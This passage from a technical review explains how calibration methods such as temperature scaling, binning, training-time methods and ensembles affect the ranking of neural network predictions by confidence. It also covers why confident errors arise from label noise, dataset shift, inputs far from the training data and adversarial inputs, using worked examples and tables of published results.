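| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
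| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| Word-averaging network, news articles in 20 categories | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 |

Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling were no better overall. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, learned nearly the same multiplier for every class and so amounted to temperature scaling. Matrix scaling recombines all the logits using a matrix, which has 10,000 entries for 100 classes. Fitted on only 5,000 held-out images, it overfitted badly and raised the ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255.

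### When a correction preserves the order

Some corrections can't affect the ranking at all. Let s(x) be the top probability for input x, and suppose a correction replaces it with f(s(x)), where f is strictly increasing, so a higher score always stays higher. Then s(x) ≥ t exactly when f(s(x)) ≥ f(t), so a threshold of t on the old scores accepts the same predictions as a threshold of f(t) on the new ones. Since this holds for every t, selective risk, AUROC and AURC all stay the same, as in the earlier example of halving every confidence.

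With two classes, temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by their top probability. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. If r is the smaller probability divided by the larger, the new top probability is 1 / (1 + r^(1/T)). An input with a smaller r therefore has a higher top probability at every temperature.

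It is a common slip to extend this to any number of classes. Rabanser lists temperature scaling among the order-preserving methods, although the same chapter goes on to discuss exceptions, and Rabanser and Papernot later dropped it from the list. With three or more classes, the new top probability is

1 / (1 + Σ r_k^(1/T))

where r_k is the probability of each other class divided by the top one. The sum depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which the top probability alone doesn't reveal. Take two inputs with the following outputs:

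| Input | Output at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Second | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Setting T = 0.5 squares the ratio of each rival class's probability to the top class's. The first input has one strong rival, whose ratio falls only from 0.65 to 0.42. The second has two weaker rivals, whose ratios each fall from 0.36 to 0.13. The second input therefore overtakes the first in confidence.

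A low temperature thus makes the second-highest class matter more and brings the ranking closer to that of the logit margin. This can improve the ranking. In the earlier example with 1,000 classes, the softmax ranked image B (0.62) above image A (0.52), although A's top class had a far larger lead over the second-highest. At T = 0.5, A ranks above B, with scores of 0.999 and 0.73.

A high temperature has the opposite effect, because it increases the combined weight of many weak rivals. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with the logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has a clear winner, and the second is almost a tie between two classes. At T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the clear winner ranks higher. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the near-tie ranks higher.

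When a change in temperature swaps the ranking of two inputs, the order stays reversed beyond the temperature at which their top probabilities are equal. For the two inputs in the table, that temperature is about 0.86, and the second ranks higher at every temperature below it. Such swaps therefore aren't necessarily very rare, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that they must be because two inputs have equal top probabilities only at isolated temperatures. Only measurements can show how often swaps happen in practice and whether they help.

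### Why binning damages the ranking

Histogram binning gives every prediction in a bin the same score. Suppose a bin holds 500 predictions at 0.99, of which 99% are right, and 500 at 0.91, of which 91% are right. Binning assigns 0.95 to all 1,000. The scores are perfectly calibrated both before and after binning, but a user who wants to accept only half of these predictions can no longer tell which half is better. Choosing at random among the ties gives an error rate of 5%, compared with 1% when choosing by the original scores.

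Ties within a bin lower AUROC whenever the original order there was better than random, as it usually is. They can also raise it by chance. Sorting the ten invented predictions from the first section into the same five equal bins raises AUROC from 0.62 to 0.69, because the mistake at 0.95 no longer ranks above three right answers in its bin.

The order-preservation proof requires a strictly increasing function, so it doesn't cover binning. Rabanser and Papernot describe histogram binning as preserving the order, but later warn that it destroys the order within bins. Histogram binning can even reverse the order of two bins if the more confident one is less accurate on the held-out data. Isotonic regression, a related method, prevents such reversals by fitting a step function that never decreases, but every flat step still creates ties.

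Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC. With several classes, binning can also change the predicted class, because it corrects each class separately. Guo and colleagues found that this tends to reduce accuracy.

### How much of the gap a better ranking could close

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier's selective accuracy falls below that of a perfect ranking at each level of coverage. Adding up these shortfalls over all levels gives the excess AURC.

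The gap at each level splits exactly into two parts. Let best(c) be the accuracy of the perfect ranking at coverage c, which is 1 until c exceeds the classifier's overall accuracy a, and a/c after that. Let actual(c) be the accuracy of the real score, and ideal(c) the accuracy from accepting the inputs on which the classifier has the highest true chance of being right. Then:

gap(c) = [best(c) − ideal(c)] + [ideal(c) − actual(c)]

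The first bracket is the error that remains even when the score ranks inputs by their true chance of being classified correctly, because a prediction with a 90% chance of being right is still sometimes wrong. The second is the ranking error described earlier, also called ranking regret.

The network in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on half of its inputs and 60% of the time on the other half. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would have an accuracy of 1, and the ideal order, which puts the 90% half first, has 0.90. If the network swaps the scores of a tenth of each half, its accuracy is 0.87. This is 0.13 below a perfect ranking. Of that gap, 0.10 would remain even with the ideal order, and the other 0.03 is ranking regret. A strictly increasing correction changes neither part, and reordering the inputs could recover at most 0.03.

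Rabanser and Papernot present the sum of their terms for label noise, approximation error and ranking error as an upper bound on the gap, but the bound doesn't hold in general. Suppose that for every input, class 1 has a probability of 0.4 and class 2 has 0.6, and the classifier always predicts class 1. At 40% coverage, a perfect ranking would have an accuracy of 1 and the classifier has 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. The label-noise term is 0.4, because even the best classifier would be wrong that often. The ranking term is zero, because all inputs are equally hard. The approximation term compares the chance that the prediction is right with the probability of class 1. Both are 0.4, so this term is also zero, even though the classifier always picks the less likely class. The printed terms add up to only 0.4, while the exact split gives a ranking regret of zero and a remainder of 0.6.

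The experiments don't depend on the bound. They compare the plain top probability with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and deep ensembles of five networks. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training and adds an extra class for abstaining. Rabanser gives these results for CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs, where the gap is the excess AURC and lower is better in every column:

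| Method | Small network: ECE | Small network: gap | ResNet-18: ECE | ResNet-18: gap | WideResNet-50: ECE | WideResNet-50: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top probability | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

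The result is clearest on the small network, where temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The evidence from the two larger networks is weaker because temperature scaling changed their ECE only modestly. On the small network, self-adaptive training left most of the calibration error in place but reduced the gap more than temperature scaling did.

The ensembles reduced the gap by 16% to 24%. Some of this reduction may reflect higher accuracy, since averaging several networks can change the predicted classes, and excess AURC isn't fully independent of accuracy. Temperature scaling never changes a prediction, so differences in accuracy can't affect its comparison with the plain top probability.

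Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a small test on Gemma 3, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but not the gap, and an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies lowered both.

The researchers also tested whether networks contain information about their errors that the top probability doesn't capture. They trained a small network to predict, from a ResNet-18's internal features, whether each of the ResNet's answers would be wrong. On CIFAR-100, this predictor's advantage over the ResNet's own confidence grew considerably during training, even after temperature scaling. The advantage grew very little when the classifier was an ensemble or used self-adaptive training. On the easier CIFAR-10, it grew little for any of the methods. The comparison used squared error, which depends on calibration as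 well as ranking, so the advantage doesn't measure ranking error alone.

### Calibration during training

Zhu and colleagues concluded that popular calibration methods often make errors harder to detect. Most of the methods they tested act during training and so produce a different network. These include mixup, label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. The table shows AUROC for three combinations of network and dataset.

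| Training method | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.848 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the ResNet-110's ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 but lowered its AUROC by almost four points. Focal loss reduced ECE more, to 0.016, with almost no change in AUROC, so a larger improvement in calibration did not mean a larger loss in ranking.

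Label smoothing also did more harm at some thresholds than at others. A threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the ResNet-110's right answers on CIFAR-10 also accepted about 45% of its wrong ones, with or without label smoothing. The nine-point drop in AUROC must therefore come mostly from stricter thresholds, which a cautious user would choose.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to these methods lowering confidence on all examples, including the easy ones, which erases some of the information about which examples are hard. On CIFAR-10, mixup and label smoothing clearly lowered the average confidence of right answers, and label smoothing also made the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more. The greater overlap is better evidence of harm than the lower confidence, which the researchers call underconfidence. Low confidence on right answers isn't a fault in itself, since even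 a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average confidence below 1 on the answers it gets right.

A selective classifier can also improve even though its confidence ranking gets worse. On three of the four networks tested on CIFAR-100, mixup gave a lower AURC than ordinary training despite a slightly lower AUROC. On two of the three, excess AURC got worse, so the improvement in AURC came from higher accuracy.

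Temperature scaling had a much smaller effect in the same study. Fitting the temperature on held-out data slightly lowered AUROC, and even choosing the best temperature on the test images improved it only negligibly. According to Rabanser and Papernot, both Galil and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva found small gains instead.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating training methods and temperature scaling as the same kind of correction. Retraining can change everything the network has learned about which inputs are hard, so it can seriously damage the ranking. Temperature scaling uses the same logits and only changes how much the weaker rival classes affect the confidence.

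Studies still disagree on whether temperature scaling helps or harms slightly, possibly because their networks were miscalibrated in different directions. Correcting overconfidence usually requires a temperature above 1, which can move near-ties up the ranking, while correcting underconfidence usually requires one below 1, which moves them down. The CIFAR networks that Zhu and colleagues trained were mostly overconfident, while Cattelan and Silva saw the largest gains on networks whose probabilities were low and evenly spread. Some gains may also come from rounding, since a temperature above 1 can separate top probabilities that 32-bit arithmetic had rounded to exactly 1.

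Changes to training can also improve calibration and ranking together. Zhu and colleagues combined two methods that look for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. One method averages the weights from successive stages of training, and the other trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights. On CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the ResNet-110's ECE from 0.041 to 0.005 and raised its AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.157 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.872.

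The same study found that, in ordinary training, AUROC declined in the last phases while accuracy was still rising. This resembles the late rise in test loss that Guo and colleagues observed. Stopping early would have preserved the better ranking but left accuracy much lower. With flat minima, AUROC kept improving until the end of training.

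## Where wrong answers get high confidence

A threshold on the top probability removes a network's low-confidence mistakes. Mistakes above the threshold still reach the user, and even a network that ranks its predictions well by confidence, such as Gogulapati's, makes some. Confident errors have several causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

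A wrong label in the test set makes a correct prediction count as an error. Suppose someone labels a clear photograph of a cat as a dog. A good network outputs 0.99 for cat, which counts as a confident error. No score computed from the photograph could flag this error, because the prediction is correct.

A few wrong labels can distort a test considerably. Suppose a network misclassifies 300 of 10,000 images, and its top probability ranks these errors with an AUROC of 0.95. If 100 random images have wrong labels, the network will be right about some 97 of them, and the test will count those as errors too. Their top probabilities look like those of any other right answers, so their AUROC is 0.5. The measured AUROC averages over all 397 apparent errors:

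(300 × 0.95 + 97 × 0.5) / 397 = 0.84

The distortion is worst among the most confident predictions. The more confident half of the images might contain only 10 real errors, but it would still contain about 50 wrong labels. This is consistent with Traub and colleagues' finding that many of the most confident apparent mistakes on CIFAR-10 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

Ambiguous images make some errors unavoidable, but they don't explain why a network would make those errors with high confidence. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, an ideal network gives each class 0.5, and a confidence threshold can reject the image. If a network instead outputs 0.99 for such photographs, it is overconfident, and the threshold will miss errors that it could have caught.

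Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add new human labels to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that selective accuracy was lower on images with more annotator disagreement. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether an annotator was careless or the image was unclear, but collecting several new labels for each confident error would help. If the annotators agree with the network, the original label was probably wrong. If they split, the image is ambiguous, and if they confirm the original label, the network made the mistake.

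### Information that the top probability leaves out

Just before the logits, a network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 of them. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the top probability reduces all the logits to one number. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that this reduction hides some confident errors. If the features change by small amounts Δ_1 to Δ_768, then

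change in top probability ≈ g_1Δ_1 + … + g_768Δ_768

where g_i is the rate at which the top probability changes with feature i. The numbers g_1 to g_768 define one direction in the space of features. Any small change at right angles to it makes the sum zero, so to first order the top probability responds to one direction and ignores the other 767.

This count is limited evidence, because any smooth score that outputs a single number responds to only one direction at each point. Even the true chance of being right, which no score can beat, has this property. The direction also differs from image to image. Shin and Kim accept that the argument gives only a necessary condition for a useful second score. Such a score must respond to changes that do not affect the top probability, but many of those changes may have nothing to do with errors.

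CANARY is a method, found by experiment, for computing a useful second score. It starts with the training images that the network classifies correctly. It finds the 512 directions in which the features of these images vary most and removes them, which leaves 256 directions for ViT-B/16. The removed directions mostly separate the classes, and the top probability already reflects that. In the remaining directions, CANARY measures the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class.

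To combine the two scores, CANARY compares each new image with correctly classified validation images. Let s_m be the share of them whose top probability is no higher than the new image's, and s_r the share whose distance is larger. The combined score is

S = w ln(s_m) + (1 − w) ln(s_r)

with a weight w chosen on ordinary validation images. Suppose image A has a high top probability but is unusual for its class, with s_m = 0.9 and s_r = 0.02, while image B has 0.5 for both. At w = 0.8, A scores −0.87 and B scores −0.69, so B ranks higher. At w = 0.95, A scores −0.30 and ranks higher, because the distance hardly counts.

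Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 shifted test sets each, for 385 combinations. Seventy-five of the sets contained artificially corrupted photographs. The other two were ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. CANARY matched or improved on the top probability's excess AURC in 382 of the 385 combinations, and on its AUROC in 379. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The table gives averages over the 77 shifted sets, except in the second column.

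| Network | AUROC of top probability, ordinary images | AUROC of top probability, shifted | AUROC of CANARY, shifted | Reduction in excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 7% |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 10% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 11% |

The gains are small, and they shrink as the network's original ranking improves. For ViT-B/16, AUROC improves by less than 0.001. The largest gain in the detailed results is 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R.

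The evidence is also weaker than the number of successes suggests. The 385 combinations involve only five networks, and many of the test sets are versions of the same photographs. The weight on the top probability was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, so the combined score could hardly do much worse than the top probability alone.

Shin and Kim tested whether the quality of the original ranking drives the gain by comparing two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with the better original ranking gained 0.0008 in AUROC, and the other gained 0.0042. This supports their explanation, but they compared only one pair, and the final stage of training may have changed more than the ranking.

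CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and suggest that detecting these errors would require a different kind of signal.

### Inputs far from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes such a network classify it with almost 100% confidence.

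The proof follows an input x as a growing factor α multiplies it, which traces a straight ray away from the origin. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each. The regions are convex, so a straight ray that leaves one can never return to it. After finitely many crossings, the ray must stay in a single region forever. From then on, each logit has the form

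z_k = α·b_k + a_k

where b_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest slope b_k eventually wins, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The top probability therefore tends to 1.

Suppose there are only two classes, and in the last region one leads the other by 0.3α − 1. At α = 10 the lead is 2 and the top probability is 0.88. At α = 20 the top probability is 0.993, and at α = 40 it is 0.99998. Temperature scaling at T = 2 halves the lead, but the top probability still tends to 1 as α grows. This limit does not hold if two or more classes tie for the largest slope, which Hein and colleagues regard as very unlikely in a normally trained network.

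The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still had a top probability above 0.95.

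Unscaled noise had a milder effect. The same network's top probability averaged 0.825 on smoothed noise and 0.949 on real CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier reported 91% confidence when they gave random noise to a digit classifier.

Training can remove much of this confidence. Hein and colleagues trained a second network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise, including noise that an algorithm had adjusted to raise the network's confidence. The second network's average top probability on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its test error was slightly lower than the first network's. On photographs of house numbers, the average fell from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images more closely, it stayed at 0.764.

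The second network's confidence still approached 100% when the researchers scaled the noise up far enough, as the theorem predicts. Avoiding this requires changing the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), for example, describes adding a class whose probability dominates those of the original classes far from the training data.

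### Corrupted and naturally shifted images

Most inputs a network receives in use are less strange than scaled noise. They may come from an out-of-focus camera or a hospital's new scanner. The correct answer is still one of the known classes, but the network makes more mistakes, and its confidence often falls less than its accuracy.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of this effect. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. They fitted the temperature on uncorrupted images, as a developer would. The table gives the quartiles of ECE across the corrupted test sets.

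| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |

Temperature scaling helped on both datasets, but on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets the ECE was still at least 0.180. A temperature fitted on clear photographs corrects overconfidence on clear photographs, but not the additional overconfidence that appears only when photographs are blurred. On shifted data about online advertisements, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

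These results concern calibration. Shin and Kim report more recent figures for ranking. They also tested on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the AUROC of the top probability.

| Network | Ordinary images | Blurred | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.684 |
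| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.554 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.698 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.669 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.826 | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.624 |

The ranking survives most of these shifts fairly well, but on ImageNet-A it is poor for every network and close to chance for ResNet-50.

When a shift lowers accuracy, a confidence threshold can let through many more errors even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, because there are more wrong answers to catch. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, both before and after the shift. At 95% accuracy, it accepts right answers to 76% of all inputs and wrong answers to 1%, so 1.3% of accepted predictions are wrong. If accuracy drops to 60%, those shares become 48% and 8%, and 14% of accepted predictions are wrong.

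Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy also fell further below the best attainable level on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied any training data. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew with the strength of the corruption.

Artificial corruptions are only a rough guide to natural changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as different mammography scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large models already trained on broad collections of data) were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. In a further test, the researchers attributed this to the earlier training, not the size of the models. The levels of overconfidence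 that Ovadia and colleagues measured in 2019 may therefore be higher than those of a current pre-trained classifier, although correcting the probabilities after training still helped.

The best correction for single networks came from Roschewitz and colleagues, who added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images used to fit the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well, and this did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shifted data. It probably works because the textures, which belong to none of the classes, push the fitted temperature up and so lower confidence on everything. That would also explain why calibration on unshifted images got worse in several of the tasks.

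### Changed class frequencies

A network can also become overconfident when the images of each class look the same as before but some classes become more common. Its outputs reflect how often each class appeared in training. If those frequencies change, the correct probability of class k is proportional to

p_k × (new frequency of k / old frequency of k)

Suppose 10% of the scans in the training data show a disease, but the network is used in a specialist clinic where 50% do. For one scan, the network outputs 0.90 for healthy and 0.10 for diseased. To correct for the clinic's higher disease rate, the formula multiplies the first by 0.5/0.9 and the second by 0.5/0.1. Both come to 0.50, so the answer given with 90% confidence has a 50% chance of being right.

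The change also damages the ranking of predictions by confidence. Suppose the network gives another scan a 0.60 probability of disease, and the corrected probability is 0.93. The network ranks the healthy prediction at 0.90 above this one, but the diseased prediction is much more likely to be right. Temperature scaling can't fix the ranking, because the correction has to treat the two classes differently.

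Developers can estimate the new frequencies without labels. They start with a guess, correct the outputs with the formula, average the corrected outputs to get a better guess, and repeat until the guess stabilizes. This works only if the network's original probabilities are reasonably accurate and the appearance of each class has not changed.

Kalita and Singh suspected that a change in class frequencies was behind the stable but wrong predictions on retinal scans. Correcting for the frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and their average consistency score. That gap isn't a measure of calibration, so the result doesn't show how much of the overconfidence came from the change in frequencies. Roschewitz and colleagues' study doesn't show this either, because in all four of its eight tasks where class frequencies changed, something else changed too, such as the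 scanner or the location.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An attacker can search for small changes to an image that make a classifier give a wrong class the highest probability, and can keep searching until that probability is very high. A high top probability therefore does not rule out an attack.

In Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the top probability averaged 0.949 on ordinary test images and 1.000, after rounding, on deliberately altered ones. Using this probability to tell ordinary images from altered ones gave an AUROC of 0.034. A value so far below 0.5 means that the altered images almost always had the higher confidence, so a stricter threshold would reject the ordinary images first. The network trained on noise averaged 0.633 on altered images, although its training had not included any.

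Other signals can help. Kalita and Singh's consistency score detected altered images much better than the top probability did, but an attacker who knows about such a check can try to evade it too.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Several of these causes involve inputs unlike the training data, but a score for unfamiliarity is an imperfect way to catch confident errors, because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The table gives four invented cases for a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs.

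| Input | Unfamiliar? | Prediction | Should a detector of unfamiliar inputs flag it? | Should a detector of wrong answers flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | No | Cat, right | No | No |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat that looks like a dog | No | Dog, wrong | No | Yes |
| Pencil drawing of a cat | Yes | Cat, right | Yes | No |
| Photograph of an aeroplane | Yes | Dog, wrong | Yes | Yes |

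The two tasks have the same target for the aeroplane, since every answer the classifier could give is wrong, but different targets for the drawing and the misleading photograph. Cases like these last two can outnumber the rest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are photographs, of which the classifier gets 90 wrong, and 100 are drawings, of which it gets 20 wrong. A score that perfectly separates drawings from photographs has an AUROC of only 0.55 for detecting wrong answers, because most errors are on photographs and most drawings are classified correctly.

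Researchers adapted the Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. It measures how far an image's features are from the average for the nearest class, relative to their normal variation. In Shin and Kim's results for ViT-B/16, its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers over the 77 shifted test sets was 0.423, which is worse than chance. A plain nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.494, and the top probability reached 0.854. On ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance did much better, at 0.807, but was still behind the top probability, at 0.853. CANARY avoids the worst of these failures by comparing an image only with its predicted class and by giving most of the weight to the top probability.

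The top softmax probability reflects how uncertain the network is between the classes it knows, and an unfamiliar input need not cause this uncertainty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a network trained on cats and dogs may classify an aeroplane confidently if it happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. In Hein and colleagues' tests, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 72% of the CIFAR-100 images, none of which belonged to a class the network knew.

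Detection based on feature distances can fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped heavily.

Even when the features contain the difference, a developer may not know which features to use. On ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues chose the most useful directions for each set of unfamiliar images, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that worked well for one set made detection worse on others.

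## What averaging does to the level of confidence

Separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their probabilities usually raises accuracy. Averaging also tends to lower the top probability, which can never exceed the average of the individual networks' top probabilities. Whether this improves calibration depends on how confident the individual networks were.

### Why an average can't be more confident than its members

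Suppose three networks classify a photograph as cat or dog, and their probabilities for cat are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The third network predicts dog with probability 0.7, so the mean of the three top probabilities is 0.80. The ensemble averages the three probabilities for cat, which gives only 0.67.

The general proof is just as short. Let p_k^(m) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let c be the class that the ensemble of M members predicts. No member can give c more than its own top probability, so

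(1/M) Σ_m p_c^(m) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_k^(m)

The two sides are equal exactly when c is a top class for every member. If all members predict the same class, the ensemble's top probability is the mean of their top probabilities. Any fall in confidence therefore comes from inputs on which at least one member gives another class a higher probability than it gives c.

Averaging therefore changes calibration in two ways, since accuracy moves too. If "gap" means the mean top probability minus the accuracy, then

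ensemble's gap = members' average gap − fall in confidence − rise in accuracy

Suppose the members have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and averaging changes these to 0.86 and 0.84. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. If the members had been calibrated, with both figures at 0.80, the same changes would have given the ensemble a confidence of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.84. As long as accuracy doesn't fall, averaging produces an underconfident ensemble if the members are calibrated or underconfident, and improves calibration if they are overconfident, unless it lowers confidence too far.

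Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. An ensemble of calibrated members that improves on their average accuracy must therefore be underconfident. The theorem assumes only the weakest form of calibration, a match between overall averages. Full calibration of the top probability implies this match, so the conclusion holds in that case too.

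### Two clues about one label

An invented example illustrates the problem numerically. A label has two equally likely values. Two networks each receive a separate clue that matches the label 80% of the time, and the clues are independent given the label. Each network assigns probability 0.8 to the value its clue indicates, so both are perfectly calibrated.

Both clues are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the networks agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, the average confidence is still 0.8, but the prediction is right in 64/68 = 94.1% of cases. When they disagree, the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, and either answer is right half the time.

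| Case | Share of cases | Top probability of the average | Accuracy | Top probability after T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks agree | 68% | 0.800 | 94.1% | 0.941 |
| Networks disagree | 32% | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.500 |

The average has an ECE of 0.096, although each member's is zero. The average and each member have the same accuracy, 80%, so the calibration error comes entirely from the fall in mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.704. A user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would reject every answer, including the 68% that should pass.

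A single temperature of 0.5 corrects both rows. It squares the ratio between the two probabilities, so 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, becomes 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.941, and an even split stays even. The correction is exact because the clues are independent, so their ratios multiply. Two matching clues that each favour an answer by 4 to 1 together favour it by 16 to 1, but averaging leaves the ratio at 4 to 1, as if the second clue repeated the first.

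Sometimes the second network's agreement adds no new evidence. If both networks received the same clue, they would always agree, and 0.8 would be the correct confidence. If the second network copied the first on a random half of the cases, the two would agree 84% of the time and be right in 85.7% of those cases, and the best temperature would be 0.77. Real ensemble members learn from the same data and make many of the same mistakes, so a developer has to measure the right temperature on labelled examples.

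Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a more extreme case and credit the general point to a 2013 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. Two calibrated scores each assign an event a probability of 0.25 or 0.75. When both assign 0.25, the event never happens, and when both assign 0.75, it always does. Their average in these cases is still 0.25 or 0.75.

### How much confidence averaging removes

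For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive an exact formula for the loss of confidence. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1, and let Y be 1 if the true label is class 1 and 0 otherwise. Their score, the deviation from calibration (DC), is

DC = average of [(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is the squared error expected if p is correct. A positive score means the error is larger than expected, so the classifier is overconfident. A negative score means it is underconfident. A calibrated classifier scores zero, but a miscalibrated one can too if its overconfidence on some inputs cancels its underconfidence on others.

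For a single input, let p̄ be the average of the members' probabilities and let V be their variance, the mean of (p_m − p̄)². Expanding the squares gives two identities:

(Y − p̄)² = mean of (Y − p_m)² − V

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_m(1 − p_m) + V

Averaging thus lowers the actual squared error by V and raises the expected squared error by V. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over inputs gives

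DC of the average = mean DC of the members − average of 2V

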